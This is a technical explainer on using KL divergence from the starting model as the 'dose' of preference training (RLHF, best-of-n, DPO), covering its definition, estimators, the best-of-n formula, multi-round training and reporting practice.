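# KL divergence from the initial policy as a measure of preference-training strength

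## What KL divergence from the starting model is, and why researchers use it as a dose

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy measures how far preference training has moved a language model from its starting point. It compares the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the same text, and it is zero when the two behave identically. Researchers plot other quantities against it, especially the score that training is meant to raise, much as a pharmacologist plots a patient's response against a dose.

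### Preference training

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call a policy (a term from reinforcement learning) and write as π. The probability of response y to prompt x is π(y|x). Preference training begins from a policy that already produces usable text, the initial policy π₀. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made π₀ by fine-tuning pretrained models to predict the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

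Their project then went through the steps that most later work copied. People compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one; the public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y), and its training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

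The difference between two summaries' scores is therefore the predicted log odds that people will prefer the first to the second. If one summary scores 1 point above another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning comes last, usually with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete response. PPO then makes tokens in better-than-expected responses more probable and tokens in worse-than-expected responses less probable, while restraining how much each update changes the policy.

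Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward because it only approximates human judgment. The gold reward is the score used to represent true quality in a given experiment. Human judges can supply it, but their labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimized policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score. Past some point, the proxy reward may keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization.

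A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. No weights change, but the procedure is a new policy because it produces high-scoring responses more often than π₀ does. Direct alignment methods don't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known one, DPO, which trains on the preference pairs themselves. For each pair, the DPO loss takes the log ratio log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) for the preferred response, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected response, and multiplies by a coefficient β. Training increases the result. The KL divergence of π from π₀ is the average of this log ratio over responses drawn from π.

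### The definition, and an example with three responses

For one prompt x, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial one is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · [ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Studies then average over prompts. In words: draw responses from the trained model, take the log ratio for each, and average. The order of the two policies matters, and swapping them generally gives a different number. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

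Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a bare answer (A), an answer with a reason (B), and an answer with a reason and an example (C). The initial model mostly gives the bare answer. People prefer the longer responses, so training makes them more likely.

| Response | Initial policy | Trained policy | Log ratio | Trained probability × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | −1.253 | −0.251 |
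| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.182 | 0.055 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.303 | 1.151 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.955 |

The KL is just under 1 nat, and nearly all of it comes from C, which the initial model produced one time in twenty and the trained model produces half the time. If training had continued until the model always answered with C, the KL would have reached log 20, or 3.0 nats, the maximum for this prompt. A model that always answered with A would have a KL of only 0.36 nats, although its responses would have no variety. KL therefore reflects how improbable the new responses were under π₀, and only indirectly how narrow the trained model's range has become.

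KL(π‖π₀) also measures how strongly, on average, a response from the trained model indicates which model wrote it. If the two models were equally likely authors beforehand, the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) gives the odds that the trained model wrote the response. In the example, a C favours the trained model by 10 to 1, while an A favours the initial model by 3.5 to 1. KL(π‖π₀) is the average logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's responses. One nat corresponds to odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which gives a 73% probability that the trained model is the author and is only weak evidence. Ten nats corresponds to about 22,000 to 1, which is practically conclusive. Single responses can give stronger or weaker evidence than these averages.

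A KL of 10 nats can amount to only a small change in each word. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to write 24-token continuations of book passages in a "positive and happy" style, aiming for a KL of 10 nats. Spread evenly, that is 0.42 nats per token, or odds of about 1.5 to 1, so a single word would rarely be enough to identify the trained model, though the whole continuation nearly always would be.

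A KL figure in nats also depends on which model is used as the initial policy. Studies choose differently, so two models that are both reported to be 10 nats from "the initial policy" may have had quite different starting points. Ziegler and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature of GPT-2, which favours its likelier tokens, and treated the sharpened model as π₀, so the sharpening itself added no KL. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, but sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

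### From a penalty to an axis

Researchers first used KL in this work to restrain training. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) drew on KL control in *Sequence Tutor*. KL control is a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from a prior policy. They kept a frozen copy of a network that had learned from real melodies or molecules, and trained another to maximize a task reward minus its KL from the frozen one. They distrusted the reward because hand-written rules of music theory or drug-likeness cover only part of what makes a good melody or molecule.

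Ziegler and colleagues carried the idea over to language models and human preferences, with the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · [ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ].

The subtracted term averages β times the KL, so researchers call it the KL penalty. Its purpose was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid and, for the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. The same study includes a chart of reward against KL, in which policies that moved further from π₀ received more reward but produced less natural text. Stiennon and colleagues then trained policies with different values of β against one reward model and had people judge the results, which improved and then got worse as the penalty weakened.

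By 2022 researchers were relying less on the KL penalty but still measuring KL. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary. Their KL typically stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. They found that reward rose almost linearly with the square root of KL. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in every reinforcement learning run except those that studied the penalty, so in the other runs KL served only as a measurement. They wrote their fitted formulas for gold reward in terms of d, the square root of KL.

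Lambert calls a penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy the most popular form of regularization, and says most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still use it as of 2026.

### Why not count steps, comparisons or β?

An experimenter chooses the step count, dataset size and penalty coefficient before or during a run, whereas KL is a result of the run. Most arguments for using KL depend on this difference, which resembles the one between the dose a doctor prescribes and the dose that reaches the blood.

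Step counts are hard to compare across runs because the size of each update depends on the learning rate and the batch. Ziegler and colleagues used a learning rate for their style tasks twice as high as for summarization, with batches twice as large, so a thousand updates in one setting have no clear equivalent in the other. KL is calculated from the two policies alone, so the learning rate does not enter into it. Model size makes step counts even harder to compare. After the same number of steps, Gao and colleagues found a lower KL for their policy of 6 billion parameters than for the one of 1.2 billion. Steps are also uneven within a single run. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the step count, so the second half of a run added about three times as much KL as the first.

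The definition of KL does not involve the learning rate, but only experiments can show whether two runs with different learning rates earn the same reward at the same KL. Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings and acknowledged that other settings might show different trends.

The penalty coefficient β is a poor measure of dose because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes end at quite different KL values. Ziegler and colleagues found that this made runs hard to compare, so for some experiments they adjusted β automatically during training to reach a chosen KL. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, and that a penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, but if it holds,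 β affects quality only through the KL it leads to.

The number of human comparisons mainly affects how well the reward model predicts people's preferences, not how far the policy moves from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues trained one set of policies on 5,000 comparisons and another on 20,000, using the same KL target for both sets within each task. Labelers preferred the output of the 5,000-comparison policy 48% of the time for sentiment and 47% for descriptive writing, close to a tie. In a different setting, Gao and colleagues found that more data improved gold scores, so it makes sense to hold dataset size fixed while varying the dose.

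KL also takes little extra computation to measure, because training with a KL penalty already produces it. Computing the modified reward requires both models' log probabilities for each sampled response, and the average difference over a batch estimates the KL. Lambert gives the procedure in a few lines of code: generate a response with the model in training, run both models over the same tokens, add up each model's log probabilities, and subtract. When β is zero, the only extra computation is running π₀ over the text. Bai and colleagues measured KL this way, on the samples the policy drew during training.

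For best-of-n there are no steps to count and no β to report. There is still a KL, and one can work it out on paper. Gao and colleagues used a formula from the appendix of Stiennon and colleagues:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the best of 6 samples from the starting model gives a KL divergence of about 1 nat, and picking the best of 54 gives about 3. Picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10, which is the target Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful continuations.

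The need for a common unit is even clearer in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which compared several training methods across 22 runs. Most of the methods had their own setting for how cautiously they trained. PPO had a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12, DPO had β from 0.05 to 5, and a method that lowers the probability of rejected responses had its own coefficient. Plain fine-tuning on preferred responses had no such setting, so its runs differed only in random seed. These settings can't be converted into one another, but every resulting policy has a KL from π₀ and an average reward. The paper reports both because a slightly higher reward is not necessarily better if the KL is much higher.

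Gao and colleagues found, however, that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. They argued for using it only within a single method, where it gave smooth and predictable curves. They chose a formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, where the formula still predicted the gold reward well. I doubt step counts would have allowed this test, since best-of-n has no steps.

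### Is it the standard measure?

The word "dose" fits studies of reward optimization fairly well. From 2019 on, researchers repeatedly used KL to study how much reward a policy could gain, or when the gain stopped being real, but it was not their only measure. Bai and colleagues also plotted their reward-model scores against the number of training samples, and reported that two reward models trained on separate halves of the data began to disagree after about 150,000 samples.

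Studies of behaviour often used a simpler measure than KL divergence: progress through the training run. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) measured the amount of RLHF in steps, taking snapshots at 50 steps and then at every hundred from 100 to 1,000, for each of eight models between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. It controlled for the amount of training because earlier work had found that this could significantly change results on tests of personality, political preference and harm. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also tracked performance by progress through the run, and reported that it rose and then declined.

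Measuring training in steps instead of KL matters more for some comparisons than for others. Within a single run, Gao and colleagues saw KL increase monotonically, so steps and KL put the snapshots in the same order, and a claim that some behaviour grows with more RLHF holds on either axis. The shape of the curve may differ, because KL accumulates unevenly. Comparisons between model sizes are less reliable when made by step count, because 500 steps may move a small model and a large one different distances from their starting points. Converting such a result to nats requires the KL logged during each run, or the saved snapshots and the initial model to compute it from.

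## Computing the KL of a trained model

The sum that defines KL(π‖π₀) runs over every response a model could give, and there are far too many to work through. Researchers estimate it from a sample:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Let the trained model write one or more responses to each prompt.
3. Run the trained and initial models over each response, and record the probability that each model gives to every token, including the marker that ends the response.
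4. For each token, subtract the initial model's log probability from the trained model's, and add up the differences.
5. Average the totals over responses and prompts.

Here is step 4 for a response of four tokens:

| Token | Trained model | Initial model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Whole response | 0.216 | 0.072 | 1.099 |

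The trained model is three times as likely as the initial model to write this response, so the log-ratio is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Programs add the logarithms of the probabilities because the equivalent method, multiplying the probabilities and then taking one logarithm, produces a number too small for a computer to store accurately when there are several hundred probabilities. Many people watch the average log-ratio during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

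### Token KL and response KL

The 1.10 nats above is the log-ratio of one response, and other responses to the same prompt would have other log-ratios. The KL is their average, which one can also build up token by token. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Hold the first few tokens fixed and average the next token's log-ratio over everything the trained model might write there. By definition, that average is the KL between the two models' next-token distributions. Adding the positions together gives the chain rule for KL:

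KL(π‖π₀) = average over responses y from π of Σₜ KL( π(·|x, y before t) ‖ π₀(·|x, y before t) ).

Both models condition on the same earlier tokens, which the trained model generated. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) relies on this identity, and *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an agent's whole lifetime, with one term per action.

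To compute the KL in the four-token example, suppose each position has only two possible tokens and the probabilities don't depend on earlier tokens. At position 1, the trained model's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the initial model's are 0.3 and 0.7, which gives a KL of 0.192 nats. Position 3 gives 0.226, and positions 2 and 4 give zero because the two models have the same probabilities there. The KL for the prompt is the sum, 0.42 nats, well below the 1.10 for the response in the table.

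### Choices that change the number

KL can be reported in nats per response or per token. A KL of 10 nats per response is 0.1 nats per token if responses have 100 tokens and 0.02 if they have 500. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n values are in nats per response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines KL as an average over the positions that the trained policy reaches. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a mean per token, and multiplies it by the response length to get the KL of the whole sequence.

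There are also two ways to average over tokens. Suppose a 10-token response and a 190-token response each have a log-ratio of 5 nats. Dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.05 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' rates gives 0.26, because the short response counts as much as the long one.

**Response length.** Every term in the chain rule is zero or positive, so the KL of the first 100 tokens is never larger than the KL of the full response. Stopping generation at 100 tokens therefore tends to give a lower KL per response than letting the model finish. Preference training can also change response length. If the KL stays at 0.02 nats per token while the typical response grows from 200 tokens to 400, the KL per response doubles from 4 nats to 8.

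The KL is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts a study includes. If both models nearly always answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, that prompt contributes almost nothing, and adding more such questions lowers the average. Training prompts may give a higher KL than held-out ones because the policy received rewards for its responses to them. Amini and colleagues used held-out prompts, the openings of 512 film reviews from an evaluation set. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the current task's prompts is a guide to forgetting of earlier tasks only when those tasks' prompts are similar.

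**Sampling temperature.** The estimate is correct only if the responses are sampled from the same distribution that supplies the trained model's probabilities. In the four-token example, greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token) would give a log-ratio of 1.10 every time, so the average would be 1.10. The trained model's KL is actually 0.42 nats, and the greedy policy's is 2.63 nats (−ln 0.072), because it always gives the same response, which has probability 0.072 under π₀. To measure the KL of a model at the temperature its users will get, such as 0.7, an experimenter has to apply that temperature when scoring as well as when sampling. Cutting off unlikely tokens in π₀ is a worse problem, because the KL is infinite if the trained model ever writes a token that π₀ can no longer produce.

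The amount of fine-tuning in the reference model varies widely, even among studies that start from a supervised fine-tuned model. Gao and colleagues trained their initial policies for two passes over human-written demonstrations. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) gave a Norwegian language model only one pass over 1,000 English examples before reinforcement learning, to preserve its Norwegian. The reference can also be a pretrained model with instructions placed before the prompt. Only the initial model receives these instructions, so changing them changes the KL even when both models' weights stay the same.

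### Direction

Swapping the two policies gives KL(π₀‖π), which averages the opposite log-ratio over the initial model's responses. Suppose that the initial model refuses a borderline request half the time and answers it half the time, and that training makes refusals rare:

| Refusals after training | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

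If the initial model refuses half the time and training makes refusals rarer, KL(π‖π₀) cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, because the initial model already complied half the time. KL(π₀‖π) grows without limit as refusals disappear, and it reaches 6.21 when the trained model refuses once in a million times. The two values swap if training instead raises refusals from one in a million to half, so KL(π‖π₀) is then 6.21. KL(π‖π₀) is therefore large when a model starts doing something that was rare, while KL(π₀‖π) is large when it stops doing something that was common.

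Bai et al. and Gao et al. use KL(π‖π₀). This direction suits the study of reward optimization because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Cohen et al. consider it the more safety-conscious choice of constraint, since it is high whenever the policy takes an action that the base policy almost never took. To measure what a model has lost, Luo et al. use KL(old‖new) on prompts from earlier tasks.

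KL(π₀‖π) is convenient to measure across a training run because one fixed set of responses from π₀ works for every checkpoint, whereas KL(π‖π₀) needs new samples from each checkpoint. Both differ from KL(π_old‖π), where π_old is a recent policy rather than the initial one. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO implicitly penalizes KL(π_old‖π). This KL measures how fast the policy is changing, and it can be small at every update even if the policy moves far from π₀ over the whole run.

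### Estimating KL with less noise

The sampled log-ratio is an unbiased estimate of the KL, but any one sample can be far off. In the four-token example, a response has a log-ratio of 1.10 with probability 54% and a negative log-ratio otherwise, down to −1.95. The true KL is 0.42 and the standard deviation of one sample is 0.82, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL would take about 380 responses.

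*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes two alternatives that use the same samples. If r = π₀(y|x)/π(y|x), the sampled log-ratio is −log r. The first alternative is half its square, (log r)²/2, which is never negative. When the two policies are close, its average is nearly the KL, because the two agree up to second order in the difference between the policies. The second is (r − 1) − log r. Adding r − 1 does not change the average, since r averages 1 over responses from π, and it cancels part of the noise, since r is high when −log r is low. The result is also never negative, because log r is at most r − 1.

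Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of bell curves. The table below gives his results for a single sample, with the standard deviation as a multiple of the true KL. It also gives measurements by Amini and colleagues on GPT-2, which they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. Their figures are averages over prompts with one response per prompt, plus or minus one standard deviation.

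| Estimator | Bell curves, KL 0.005 | Bell curves, KL 0.5 | GPT-2, KL 6.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled log-ratio | 20 | 2 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| Half the squared log-ratio | 1.42 (bias 0.2%) | 1.73 (bias 25%) | |
| (r − 1) − log r | 1.42 | 1.7 | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Sum over the whole vocabulary | | | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

Schulman's alternatives are far better when the policies nearly coincide, as they do before and after a single update. They lose most of their advantage once the KL reaches half a nat, and at the distances preference training covers they can be worse than the plain log-ratio. Half the squared log-ratio must average at least KL²/2, so for a policy 10 nats from its starting point, it would give an estimate of 50 nats or more on average.

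Rare responses cause trouble for the estimator (r − 1) − log r. After training on positive reviews, GPT-2 occasionally still wrote a negative one, which was much more probable under the initial model. For such a response r was enormous, and a single one could dominate the average. The estimator is unbiased in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute its shortfall from 6.76 to numerical instability. They applied it to whole responses. By the chain rule, one can also apply it at each token and add the results. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) does this in a training penalty. The ratios for single tokens are less extreme. In the four-token example, correcting each token separately cuts the standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.46, while correcting the whole response only cuts it to 0.77.

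Amini and colleagues proposed the estimator in the last row of the table. The trained model writes a response as before, but at each position the program calculates the exact KL between the two next-token distributions by summing over the entire vocabulary, instead of using only the token that the model chose. This is an instance of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be calculated exactly. The estimate is unbiased, never negative, and has a variance no higher than that of the sampled log-ratio. On GPT-2 it roughly halved the variance, about the same gain as doubling the number of responses. It removes the noise completely in the four-token example, because the distributions there don't depend on earlier tokens. A real model's distributions do, so some noise remains from the choice of text.

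Whether the full sum takes much memory depends on what a program stores. Sun and colleagues said that calculating the KL over the whole vocabulary at each step uses a lot of memory, and Schulman gave simpler code as a reason to store only the chosen token's log probability. Amini and colleagues note that the model must compute the full distribution anyway to sample from it. Samuel and colleagues, who used the full sum in training, called the extra overhead negligible and the sampled log-ratio "very rough and ill-behaved". For an evaluation after training, the full sum is the better default.

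Some code sets negative token log-ratios to zero. Sun and colleagues found this in AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for preference training, and noted that it reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it. The bias can be large, raising the average from 0.42 to 0.78 in the four-token example. A curve plotted from such logs will be stretched along its KL axis.

No estimator works well when the trained policy occasionally produces responses that are extremely improbable under the initial policy. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that behaves like the chat model Llama 2 99% of the time and otherwise produces one bizarre string of tokens, whose log probability under Llama is about −1,340. The policy's KL from Llama is 13.35 nats. A sample of 50 responses would have a 61% chance of missing the string, which would give a KL estimate of about −0.01. A sample that included it once would give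 an estimate of almost 27. The full-vocabulary sum would help only a little, because it would include the string's first token but not the rest unless the model had started to write it.

### The formula for best-of-n

The best-of-n formula introduced earlier follows from a short derivation. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score lower than a given one. If no single response is at all likely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a response drawn from π₀. Best-of-n takes the highest of n such draws. The chance that all n fall below u is uⁿ, so the probability density of the highest is n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The log-ratio at u is therefore

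log n + (n − 1)·log u.

The KL is the average of this over best-of-n's own choices. The average of log u for the highest of n draws is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

For large n the formula is close to log n − 1, so each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

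The derivation fails when the same response can be sampled more than once. A likely response occupies a range of u. Best-of-n shifts probability towards the top of that range, and the formula counts this shift as KL even though every u in the range gives the same text. The earlier example with three possible responses shows the effect even at small n. The initial model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward is highest for C and lowest for A. Best-of-4 chooses them with probabilities 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, for a KL of 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Best-of-1,000 nearly always chooses C, for a KL of 3.0 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

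The error is small when every response is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that if π₀ gives no response a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, a δ of 5 in a billion keeps the error below 0.01 nats. A 50-token response with an average probability of one half per token is far less likely than that, so the formula should be accurate for long, varied answers. It is unreliable for short factual questions and for prompts that often get a stock reply. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula had a large error even at n of about 20.

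They also proposed a better estimate, which needs only the probability ε that π₀ gives to the response that best-of-n selected. With s = (1 − ε)ⁿ, it is

s·[ log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + (1 − s)·log[ (1 − s)/ε ],

averaged over several selections. It approaches the original formula when ε is tiny and log(1/ε) when n is large, and it never exceeds the original formula. Beirami and colleagues believe that on average it is still an upper bound on the true KL. They have no proof, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. The estimate can be noisy when a high-reward response turns up in some batches of n and not in others.

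The correction moves best-of-n points to the left on existing plots. Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same gain would therefore still hold, and the gap could only widen. Their fitted best-of-n coefficients are less reliable, because any error in the formula grows with n and would distort the right side of the curve more than the left.

### Successive rounds of training

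Developers often train a model in rounds, with each round starting from the previous result. The sum of the KLs from each round can be lower or higher than the final model's KL from the original model.

Suppose that a model adds a disclaimer to 1% of its answers. A first round of training raises the rate to 10%, and a second raises it to 50%. The first round has a KL of 0.14 nats and the second has 0.51, which sum to 0.66 before rounding. The KL of the final model from the original is 1.61, about two and a half times as much. If the second round had instead undone the first, both rounds would have had a positive KL, but the final model's KL from the original would have been zero.

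The reason is that the two rounds average over different responses. Writing π₁ and π₂ for the models after each round,

KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + average over responses from π₂ of log( π₁/π₀ ).

The last term averages the first round's log-ratio over responses from π₂, whereas the first round's KL averages it over responses from π₁. In the example, disclaimers are five times as common after the second round as before it, so their large first-round log-ratio counts five times as much in the last term as in that KL.

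A true distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. Neither KL nor its square root, d, satisfies it. In the disclaimer example, the two rounds have d values of 0.38 and 0.71, which add up to 1.09, but the final model's d from the original is 1.27. Calling d a distance is reasonable for policies that are close together but loose for models several nats apart.

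Cohen and colleagues show how badly the triangle inequality can fail for KL. In their example, a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action, but a model trained to imitate that person is slightly unsure and takes it 1% of the time. A third policy behaves exactly like the imitator. The third policy's KL from the imitator is zero, and the person's KL from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, yet the third policy's KL from the person is infinite. Training a model to imitate people makes KL(people‖model) small, so a small KL between a later policy and that model doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to the people. If the original weights still exist, the KL of a model trained in several rounds can be measured directly by sampling responses from the final model and scoring them under the original one.

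### What to report

For other researchers to place their own models on the same axis, a study needs to state:

- **The formula.** It should show which policy supplies the samples, and the study should say how the code handles negative values.
- **The reference.** Name the exact checkpoint, its temperature, and any instructions that only one of the two models received.
- **The prompts.** Give their source and number, and say whether the policy trained on them.
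- **The sampling settings.** These include temperature, any cut-off for unlikely tokens, the maximum length and the number of responses per prompt.
- **Nats per response, with the average response length in tokens.** Readers can then convert to nats per token.
- **A standard error calculated across prompts.** Responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so treating them all as independent makes the error look too small.
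- **For best-of-n, the value of n** and whether the KL comes from the formula or from an estimate.
- **For several rounds of training, the KL from the model that began the first round**, measured directly.

Saving the sampled responses with both models' token log probabilities takes little storage and lets anyone recalculate the KL per token, for shorter responses, or for a subset of the prompts without running either model again.

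## Training models to a range of KL values

Plotting anything against KL takes several policies at different distances from the same π₀. Experimenters have five usual ways to make them:

| Method | What the experimenter sets | When the experimenter learns the KL |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints along one run | The steps at which to save | After measuring each checkpoint |
| Separate runs, fixed penalty | β | After measuring each run |
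| Separate runs, adjustable penalty | A target KL | Roughly, before training |
| Best-of-n | n | Before sampling, from the formula |
| DPO | β and the number of epochs (passes over the preference pairs) | After sampling from each model |

### Checkpoints along one run

Saving checkpoints takes the least compute, because one run supplies the whole series of models. If KL grows with the square of the step count, as Gao and colleagues found without a KL penalty, then its square root grows in proportion to steps. Checkpoints saved at equal intervals are then about equally spaced on the square-root axis that many plots use. With a strong penalty, KL rose and then levelled off, so late checkpoints have nearly the same KL.

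One team observed quadratic growth in KL, but this doesn't hold everywhere. The RLHF Book lecture shows a training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on automatically checked answers, with no KL penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated.

Checkpoints from one run are also not independent, because an odd habit the policy picks up early may persist in every later checkpoint. A reader can't then tell from the plot whether the habit is an effect of KL or an accident of that run. The obvious check is to repeat the run with a second seed.

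### What a fixed penalty leads to

With a penalty, training maximizes the average of r(x, y) − β·[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. The best possible policy has an exact formula, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, derives roughly as follows. Define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β·[log π* − log π₀ + log Z]. Put this in place of r, and the log π₀ terms cancel, leaving

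β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the maximum is at π = π*. The optimal policy is obtained by multiplying each response's initial probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, an operation called exponential tilting.

Take the earlier prompt with three possible responses, and let A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

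| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 |

When β is large, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from π₀ is roughly the variance of the reward under π₀ divided by 2β², so halving β about quadruples the KL. The KL grows more slowly as it nears its maximum. A sweep therefore covers the range of KL values better if each β is a constant fraction of the previous one.

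The relationship between β and KL in the table holds only for this prompt and these rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) accounts for this by using the ratio of the penalty coefficient to the overall scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward models to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the initial policy's responses, which makes a given β more comparable between reward models. The KL at a given β still varies between prompts. When all the likely responses to a prompt score about the same, the optimal policy stays close to the initial policy at any moderate β.

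Real training also stops short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward at various KLs by drawing many continuations from the initial model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). PPO's reward was still well below that estimate after the 2 million episodes they used in their main experiments. Longer training closed most of the gap. If a run ends early, its KL depends on β, the learning rate, the seed and the stopping point.

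Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001. At the optimum for that coefficient, one extra point of reward would multiply a response's relative probability by e^1000, which no run gets near. The KL penalty was usually less than 0.1 reward points, so the length of training must have determined the final KL almost by itself.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports human ratings of models trained with a range of KL coefficients. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. These values are hard to apply to another reward model, whereas the KL of each run would have been easier to compare.

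### Adjusting β to hold a target

Ziegler and colleagues got around the problem by choosing the KL and letting β follow. After each update their controller computed the relative error,

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1·e. If the KL is above target, β rises and pulls the policy back. The limit means that β changes by at most 2% at a time, so doubling it takes about 35 adjustments. Their style runs had roughly 2,000 batches, enough for β to move by several orders of magnitude if necessary. Besides the 10 nats for positive sentiment, they set targets of 6 for descriptive writing and 8 for a test with a simulated labeler.

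Making a series of models this way takes one training run per KL value, but each model's KL ends up close to its target. The controller only regulates the average, so the KL may be far above the target on some prompts and near zero on others.

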